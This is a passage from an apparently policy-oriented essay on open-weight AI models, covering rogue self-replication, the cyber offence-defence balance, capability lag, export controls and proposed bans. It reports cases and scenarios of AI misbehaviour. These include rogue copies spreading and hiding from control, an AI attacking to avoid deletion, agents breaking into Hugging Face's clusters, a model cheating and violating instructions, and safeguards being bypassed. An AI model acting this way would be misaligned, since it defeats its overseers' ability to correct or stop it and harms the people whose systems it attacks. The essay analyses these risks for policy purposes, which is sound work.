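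Text files also make it easy for agents to change. An agent that edits its own instructions produces a slightly different successor, and natural selection can act on those differences. Model weights vary less readily because computers normally copy files exactly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) showed that small language models can reproduce with variations and improve through selection. But selection also favoured fewer copying errors, and a language model, unlike any living thing, can reduce its errors to zero, which may halt its evolution. Hintze concludes that it is still too difficult and expensive for a large model to reproduce by training its own offspring. A rogue population of large models would probably have to adapt through what its members learned and wrote down.

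### How much replication would matter

Sceptics can accept nearly all these results and still doubt that rogue copies would matter much. A large model needs a lot of expensive hardware, which makes it conspicuous, and a network of cheap devices is surprisingly weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them TV boxes. A network that size would have about as much computing power for running AI models as 40 H100s, which anyone could rent for a total of $100 to $160 an hour. Two copies of Kimi K3 need 36 H100s just to hold their weights.

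Growth would also take time. Going from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or about nine weeks if each doubling takes three days. Meanwhile, large files would be moving between household devices that don't normally exchange data. Internet providers could notice this traffic and quarantine the affected customers.

The sceptics' other main argument is that rogue copies would have to compete with better-funded companies, starting from an open-weight model already some months behind those companies' own. To avoid falling further behind, the copies would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with a tiny fraction of the hardware. Expanding would make them easier to find. On this view, by the time a model can survive without human control, defenders will already have a better one.

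The leading companies are also less alarmed by replication than they once were. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have found better measures of danger, or the old threshold may have become inconvenient as models approached it. The policies alone aren't enough to tell which.

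People who take the danger more seriously reply that the sceptics' description will soon be out of date. In Air and colleagues' test, the success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, succeeded a third of the time. A 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download and run on a powerful home computer matched GPT-5.4. Each such step lowers the income a copy needs and increases the number of machines it can use.

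Detection may also be harder than it sounds, because moving enormous files and starting new models is suspicious on a home network but routine at an AI company. Defenders could limit the number of copies without finding every one, but the last few could be very hard to remove, as they were with Emotet, and each would hold everything it needed to start again.

This reply makes a convincing case that rogue copies could persist, but a weaker one that they could become powerful. Cheaper hardware and better models help legitimate users at least as much as they help rogue copies, so progress alone doesn't let the copies catch up. A small population that can't be eliminated might resemble computer crime, which costs a lot of money but doesn't threaten civilisation. It would be far more dangerous if a few copies were enough to do serious damage, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen.

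A lasting rogue population could also interfere with a pause. If the leading laboratories stopped training more powerful models so they could work on safety, rogue copies would not stop with them. The copies would probably make slow progress on whatever hardware they could get, but their existence would give every government and company another reason to fear falling behind. Governments able to enforce a worldwide pause could presumably restrict the copies' access to chips too, but they would find it harder to reach a few dozen machines scattered across uncooperative countries than a handful of large data centres in known locations.

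## Whether defenders can keep ahead of attackers who have the same models

A few rogue copies on scattered machines could do serious damage only if they got past the defences of people who also have AI. Whether they could depends on the offence-defence balance. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people use that term for several things, including how tempting an attack is, how difficult it is and how much damage it does. These do not always change together. For example, good backups reduce the damage from ransomware without making the attack harder to carry out.

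### Why equal access does not mean equal benefit

Suppose an attacker and a hospital download the same model on the same day. The attacker needs to find only one way in, while the hospital has to close all of them, including those in scanners it bought fifteen years ago and can't easily switch off for repairs. But because the hospital owns the network, it can inspect its systems without hiding, start before anyone attacks, and disconnect a machine that behaves oddly. Its software suppliers have a further advantage, because one fix protects every customer who installs it.

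In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both sides invest more. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their answer for cybersecurity, more investment tends to help the attacker when both sides are investing little, and the defender when both are already investing a lot.

A toy model shows how this can happen. A program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then

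100 × *p*(1 − *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and the defender after that. But if one flaw is enough to get in, the attacker's chances don't fall much until the defender is extremely thorough.

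The model probably underestimates defenders when both sides use the same AI, because their searches won't be independent. Two copies of one AI will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so a defender who searches first removes much of what the attacker would have found. Shared blind spots therefore help the defender here, although they make similar AIs bad at checking each other's work.

All this assumes that the defender searches at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, and many companies invest very little. A small clinic with no security staff gains almost nothing from being able to download GLM-5.2 for free.

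### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

Defenders can also try to search with a better model than the attacker has. How much better depends on the capability lag, which several groups measured for hacking in 2026.

The estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Nobody was defending the network, so both models would probably do worse against an alert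 company.

Other estimates are close to this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February, although it put the model's overall ability closer to that of a model from December 2025. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, suggested five to seven months, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

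These figures give no sign that the gap is widening. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warned that the narrowing might not last, because two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. In one set of 410 attempts, it built 50 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference could easily be chance, so on that test, at least, an open-weight model had caught up with the April jump in about five months. The gap to models that laboratories keep for internal use may be growing, but outsiders can't measure it.

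A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in hacking ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the best models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead 2.8 times as long.

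However, an attacker can make up some of this by spending more. When Lyptus Research let one closed model use five times as much text to work through its tasks, the length of task it could manage rose from about 3 hours to more than 10. If open-weight models gain as much from using more text, an attacker with an older model and plenty of computing power could match a defender who has the latest model but uses less computing power. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on its simulated network at about $85 for the Claude models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Governments and large companies can outspend nearly any criminal, but most of the organisations they want to protect cannot.

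### What a lead of six months buys

Suppose the best closed model can find a certain flaw today, and open-weight models will be able to find it in six months. If the software's maker writes a fix and users install it within two weeks, attackers with open-weight models arrive five and a half months too late. If the flaw is in a device that takes fourteen months to update, they have eight months in which to use it. The period of exposure is

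*time to fix* − *lag*,

or zero if the fix comes first. The same subtraction works for an attacker who is level with the defenders or ahead of them.

| Attacker's model | Exposure if the fix takes two weeks | Exposure if the fix takes fourteen months |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months behind | None | 7 months |
| Six months behind | None | 8 months |
| Four months behind | None | 10 months |
| Level with the defenders' | 2 weeks | 14 months |
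| Three months ahead | 3½ months | 17 months |

People who argue over whether open-weight models lag far enough behind to be safe are often thinking of different equipment. It makes no difference to a well-maintained web browser whether the lag is four months or seven, but no plausible lag is long enough to protect a neglected device.

The bottom two rows describe a rogue system from a leading laboratory. OpenAI's internal research model was in roughly that position in July, since defenders outside the company had nothing newer to search with. Giving outside defenders early access to the laboratories' best models helps against an attacker like that, but restricting open-weight models does not.

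The eight-month figure is also a best case for the slow device. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong, which is usually easier than finding the flaw without the fix. A model too weak to discover the flaw might still be able to do the comparison. The device could then be exposed for thirteen and a half months, starting the day everyone else is safe.

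In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. It offered the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, a coalition of large technology and security companies, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That total partly reflects work still to be done, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

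An open-weight developer can also give defenders early access, but only until it releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. It released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says the company reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects. Two weeks is just long enough for the fast fix in the example. Glasswing's members had about five months, which would be enough to fix far more software but still not the device.

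The Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, doubts that defenders can keep winning by staying more skilful than attackers. Its commentary on Mythos Preview calls that effort "a treadmill" that AI has sped up. An alternative is to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. For example, a mechanical valve that releases pressure whatever the control software commands will keep working without updates as attackers' models improve.

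### The GLM-5.3 report and the replies to it

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced for Anthropic that defenders' head start was over, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete working attacks on software by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the model significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

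The result about safeguards matters less than it seems. Stronger refusals would have put off casual users, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so the comparison that matters is between a model someone controls access to and a model no one does. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding about ability doesn't rest on Anthropic's word alone. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

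The report revived the summer's argument about open weights. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Dario Amodei, who is more cautious. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. Her view is compatible with all of Anthropic's findings about hacking.

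Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, and thought this weakened the case for a ban. Three weeks later Lambert was less sure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October", followed by a suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The people responding were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

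The evidence from both months is inconclusive. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, as Hugging Face couldn't at first, so five quiet weeks are weak evidence of safety. A surge in disclosures is also ambiguous, because it can happen when defenders find and report more flaws. It would be more useful to know how many flaws attackers exploited before a fix was ready, and how long fixes took to reach users. If the number of flaws exploited before a fix rose sharply after an open-weight release, the case for open weights would be seriously weaker. If it stayed flat while disclosures rose, that would mean defenders were keeping ahead.

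Defenders who adopt GLM-5.3 also face the risk that the model may not follow their instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found the model carried out some multistage attacks but also violated its instructions. A company that uses such a model to defend its network has to monitor the model as well as intruders.

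### Biology, where a lead helps less

Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied considerably across the military technologies they examined. Some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that parts of biology may also favour the attacker, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which the attacker already has the advantage in biology and AI may increase it.

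Much of the problem is time. Vaccines usually take years to develop. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. AI might shorten the design stage to days, but the later stages would still be slow.

A software company can fix a flaw before any attacker knows about it, but health authorities can't vaccinate everybody in advance against each pathogen that somebody might design, even with a list of a thousand candidates from a better model. Vaccination would therefore begin only after an attack, and a six-month lead over the attacker's model would help very little. The attacker's laboratory work is slow and often fails, which gives defenders some protection before an attack but doesn't help once the pathogen is spreading.

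A lead is more useful for defences that work against many diseases at once, such as the air filters that Buterin recommends, because people can install them early. But installing them also takes a long time. If fitting out a country's public buildings took five years, a six-month lead would be enough for a tenth of the work.

Defenders could also lose their lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* considers a field in which models approach a performance ceiling, so a more advanced model does the task hardly any better. Defenders then can't rely on having more capable models, and the outcome depends on whether the task itself favours attackers.

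### The December dispute over cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and software updates from eavesdroppers and forgers, also raises the question of whether people should look for weaknesses at all. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

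The Trump administration had asked the laboratories to go further and pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. It is unclear whether all of them did. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Official statements about the danger were hard to reconcile. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the US government, called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

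The day before the companies' statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies. But people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and discloses this.)

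Disclosure is the easier half of the dispute. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison between software flaws and land mines. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because such flaws are hard to keep secret and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. An army that publishes a map of its mines helps the enemy and learns nothing from outsiders. Announcing that the new weaknesses exist is like publishing a software flaw, because it gives people a reason to replace old encryption. Publishing the method would be more like publishing the map, because it would help attackers until the replacement is finished. The companies' compromise is therefore sensible, although an organisation that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

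Whether to pause the research may depend on whether the cryptography is old or new. Everyone already knows that the old kind has to be replaced, so a better attack on it adds little to defence and creates something worth stealing. Goldwasser's argument is much stronger for the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published results, found with AI, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. The attack would need quantum computers of astronomical size, so it threatens nothing in use. But if the new standards did have a serious weakness, discovering it now would do far less harm than discovering it after the whole world had adopted them.

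If open-weight models could repeat the discovery six months after the closed ones, an organisation that needed three years to replace its encryption would be exposed for two and a half years. The computing power required may delay most attackers for longer than that. But replacing encryption can't protect messages that attackers have already intercepted and stored, which they could read once they had the method.

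### When the attacker is a rogue AI

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from human attackers or from tests that simulate them. Some of it applies directly to runaway AI agents, because patching a flaw blocks them as well as criminals, and devices that are slow to be patched are equally exposed to both.

Evidence about how often people attack carries over to AI much less well, because most people fear being caught. A thief with a 5% chance of success and a 95% chance of prison usually won't try. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers an AI that expects its developer to delete or replace it. If it wants to survive, even a small chance of success is better than certain defeat, so it may attack at odds that would deter any sensible person. Defenders therefore couldn't rely on deterrence and would have to be able to stop the attack. Such an AI might also fail early and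 visibly, which would at least warn people.

Criminals also tend to choose easy or profitable targets, so a company can protect itself fairly well by being harder to attack than other companies. OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face in July because they inferred that it held particular information, so being better defended than other companies would not have made it a less likely target.

A rogue AI can also make many attempts at once. If each of 300 copies had an independent 1% chance of getting into a system, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 95%. Real copies would do worse, because they would share ideas and mistakes and the first clumsy attempt might alert the defenders. But a human gang can't easily recruit 300 skilled hackers, so what gangs have managed is a poor guide to what a rogue AI could do.

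Stopping such a system may take more than good defences at home. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would in many scenarios fail to stop a bad one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of what people can.) Attack may be easier than defence, the good AIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is needed.

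Suppose a rogue AI is running on computers it has hijacked from a dentist, a school and a shipping firm in three countries. To remove it, a defending AI might have to break into those computers, which is a crime in most places even with good intentions. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that does what its owner intends will have an owner who must obey the law and is liable for damage. LeCun's good AI might therefore not be allowed to stop the bad one, which ignores the law. Asking for permission each time would be slow, and OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's clusters in July.

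People could give the defending AI standing permission to enter any computer and act without waiting for approval. But that AI would be very like the system they feared, and if it turned out to be misaligned, it would already have the access a rogue AI has to steal. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, and concludes that the only workable options may be extreme. One is to prevent anyone from building such AIs, by force if necessary. Another is to rely on friendly AIs that people can no longer correct or switch off.

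That conclusion applies to systems considerably more powerful than any now in use. Narrower permissions would mostly be enough against a weaker rogue AI. A hosting company can shut down its own servers, software makers can send out fixes, and courts could authorise certain clean-up operations in advance, as they already authorise searches. Anyone can secure their own network without permission from others. These measures work when defenders can survive the first attack and respond over days or weeks. They would not be enough against a system that needed to succeed only once, for instance by releasing a pathogen, because defenders would have to reach it on other people's machines before it acted.

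## What can still be controlled once weights are public

A developer has more control over a model before publishing its weights than anyone has afterwards. Before release, the developer can test the model, retrain it, leave knowledge out of it or keep it closed. After release, governments and companies can only try to control what a copy needs to run, such as chips, servers and money.

### Making the model dangerous before someone else does

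Ordinary safety tests measure a model as its developer trained it, but anyone who downloads it can retrain it. OpenAI tried to allow for this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with good engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused, without making it less capable. They also gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology, and separately trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

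Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. It roughly matched o3 on biology tests from an outside group, SecureBio. It answered written questions well but was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking practice barely helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a simulated attack on a small network without hints.

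A decision about release should depend more on how gpt-oss compared with models that people could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally slightly better at biology than those models. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models in the same way, so the real difference was probably even smaller.

The method has held up better than the result. gpt-oss passed largely because it wasn't very capable, and a year later GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on software by itself. Wallace and colleagues warned that comparing each model only with those already released can let the danger gradually increase. They tested only for misuse. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks a model's ability to improve itself, but they left this out because they judged gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area. An equivalent test for rogue AI would involve training a model to copy itself, hide and earn money, then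 measuring how long it kept running.

METR reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but would not disclose them.

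If outsiders don't know what score would have stopped a release, they can't tell whether the developer changed it afterwards. The result could easily have depended on one test, since o3 had already beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests. METR also points out that OpenAI's description of a potential attacker left out some plausible cases. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights, which someone else could then build on.

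### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most safeguards come late in training, when the model already knows the dangerous material and only learns not to share it. Researchers have tried to make such safeguards harder to remove, with little success. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study from the University of Oxford, AISI and the research group EleutherAI, cites many experiments in which several hundred steps or fewer of further training undid them.

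In the study, researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models performed as well as usual on other tasks. They still performed poorly on tests of dangerous biology after others tried to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,500 novels.

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that such a model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. That is too strong, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a web browser might find it without help. The attack was also cheap. By a common rule of thumb, retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes roughly ten hours on one H100 and costs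 $25 to $40. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend tens of thousands of times as much. Filtering clearly makes misuse harder, but nobody knows how much harder for a determined group.

OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and the model was no worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model that had seen the full amount. This result does little to contradict the study, because halving the text is much weaker than removing it. A model that reads a fact fifty times instead of a hundred will probably still learn it.

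Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project by AE Studio and Anthropic, tested a way to avoid this. For each risky subject, they added a small group of neurons to every layer of a model. When the model trained on virology text, they updated the virology neurons more often than the rest of the network, which they sometimes froze. Most of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in neurons that the developer could later delete.

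In a test on an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. Restoring the knowledge through hostile retraining was about as hard as in a model trained on filtered data. By contrast, a method for making a finished model forget a subject failed almost completely, because retraining brought the knowledge back.

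Modules also worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. This matters because nobody has accurately labelled the whole internet.

With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model. A developer could give a vetted laboratory the version with the virology module and publish the weights of a version without it. The developer would have to delete the module from the published file, because anyone could turn a disabled module back on.

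The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size on the deleted subject, which is encouraging, but they still knew more about it than smaller models did. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

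These techniques remove or isolate knowledge of particular subjects, so they limit what a misaligned model could do but don't improve its goals. Virology is a fairly distinct subject that a model can do without. Planning, persuasion and deception appear in nearly every novel and history book, so it's hard to see what a developer would filter out or confine to a module. Hacking is somewhere in between, because it depends heavily on programming skill.

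### Chips, servers and the rule of 19 November

Export law shows how much control a developer gives up by publishing weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, they were down for 18 days. Lawfare notes that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order. A similar order could not have shut down GLM-5.2 worldwide, because its weights were already public.

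Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most obvious is computing power, because chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a large model needs a lot of them.

Until November 2026, US chip controls had a large gap. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

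The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application individually. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence and must investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

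It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions.

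Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that operate as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes about 24 H100s, so a data centre could run about thirty copies for Chinese customers without reaching the threshold.

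The rule therefore does little against a rogue copy of an open-weight model, which would need far fewer chips and could rent them in the name of a company from any country. A rule aimed at rogue AI would have to cover rentals of a few dozen accelerators and check customers of every nationality. This would considerably burden small companies, though banks already run similar checks on new account holders. Such a rule would also miss hijacked machines and chips that people own.

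The rule will probably affect open weights mainly through future models, which Chinese laboratories will find harder to train if they can't rent chips abroad. That would probably lengthen the capability lag, which would help anyone who relies on warning time but hurt defenders who need a strong model of their own. The rule doesn't cover chips already in China or chips made there.

In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also abolished the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had applied the category only to certain advanced closed models, so its removal changes nothing for published models.

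Hosting companies are another point of control. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments abandon export controls that don't work and focus more on the firms that provide access to models. This would cover the many people who rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, but not an attacker who runs a small model on their own good graphics card.

### Limiting distillation

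Governments could also act before weights are published, by trying to slow the development of open-weight models. Distillation takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that it partly defeats chip controls. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it. If he is right, restricting chips without restricting distillation would not reliably preserve much of the American lead.

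Large-scale distillation has a natural point of control, because the distiller has to buy an enormous number of answers from the company whose model it wants to imitate. That company can look for accounts that behave like a distiller's. But a determined buyer can spread its requests over thousands of accounts or use resellers, and tighter checks would also inconvenience honest customers who buy a lot.

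The technology companies that signed the July 2026 letter did not want worries about distillation used to justify restricting open weights. They preferred targeted legal and commercial frameworks, which Amodei described as the same measure he was proposing. They and Amodei may still disagree about what those frameworks should do. A commercial framework could mean selling distillation rights, as Hedlin suggests, which would help open models catch up faster, while a crackdown would slow them down.

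Limits on distillation could also make models more independent of each other. Developers that couldn't train on a rival model's answers would need other data, so their models would be less likely to share its faults. Supporters of many competing AIs therefore have their own reason to want such limits, although the open models they rely on would be weaker for a while.

### What a ban would have to forbid

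People who debate a ban on dangerous open-weight models can have very different laws in mind.

| What the law forbids | Whom it binds | What enforcement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model that fails a safety test | Developers, and anyone who publishes a modified version | Tests, and cooperation between governments |
| Hosting the model or renting it out | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Removal orders and checks on customers |
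| Using it in a business | Law-abiding companies | Audits |
| Keeping a copy | Everyone with a computer | Searches of private machines |

In the summer of 2026, American officials were considering a ban on business use. This is the least useful of these controls against rogue AI because, as Amodei objected, it restricts the people least likely to cause harm. Tech Policy Press compares the wider claim that no ban can work to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." It argues that safety reviews mean little unless someone can block the models that fail.

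Stopping people from owning model weights is harder than stopping them from owning guns. Gun laws can work without being perfect because each gun costs money to make and someone has to carry it to the buyer, whereas a single surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. Pirated films spread the same way, and they remain easy to find after decades of enforcement. But a very large model, unlike a film, needs a rack of expensive chips to run, so a government would find it much easier to stop people from running one on a large scale than to stop them from owning it.

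A ban on possessing model weights would be close to unenforceable without intrusive surveillance, because Kimi K3 fits on a portable hard drive and a 27-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick. Just Security points out that controlling who may download a model would require developers to check every customer's identity, which would defeat the purpose of open access.

A ban on publishing is far more practical. The leading open-weight models come from about eight companies in China, the United States and France, so three governments could cover nearly all of them. Compliance would be easy to check, since nobody can publish a model secretly. China would have to join, which Amodei thinks is possible, at least on biological weapons.

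Inspectors could easily notice a violation of such an agreement, but they could not reverse it once the prohibited model was online, so the penalties would have to be severe enough to deter every developer beforehand. Weights could also still become public through theft or leaks. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan.

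Many more organisations can modify a leading model than can train one. Lawfare reports that two days after the order against Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. There is no sign that Rio's model is dangerous. But if clever retraining made an approved model dangerous, an agreement among eight companies would not stop a ninth organisation from publishing the result. The agreement would therefore work best if the original developers left out knowledge that retraining could bring back and tested their models as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

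### The same measure against different threats

Most of these measures are much better against some threats than others.

| Measure | A person misusing a published model | A published model running loose | A closed laboratory's own model breaking out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing after hostile retraining | Can prevent the release | Helps if the test covers copying and survival | No help |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from open models | Helps most in biology | Limits the damage | No help |
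| The November chip rule | Delays stronger models | Little help against existing copies | No help |
| Identity checks on small rentals of chips | Some help | Makes it harder to find a home | Helps once the model leaves the laboratory |
| A ban on publishing dangerous models | Helps with future models | Helps with future models | No help, and may disarm outsiders |

None of the controls on published weights would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and a strict ban could have left the company without GLM-5.2. A ban on only the most dangerous models might have allowed GLM-5.2, which was somewhat behind the frontier.

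That kind of exception would become less helpful over time. If governments fixed the limit at a certain level of hacking ability, laboratories would keep building stronger closed models, so the gap between a rogue frontier system and the best model outsiders could run themselves would grow every year. Vetted access to rival developers' closed models could fill part of the gap.

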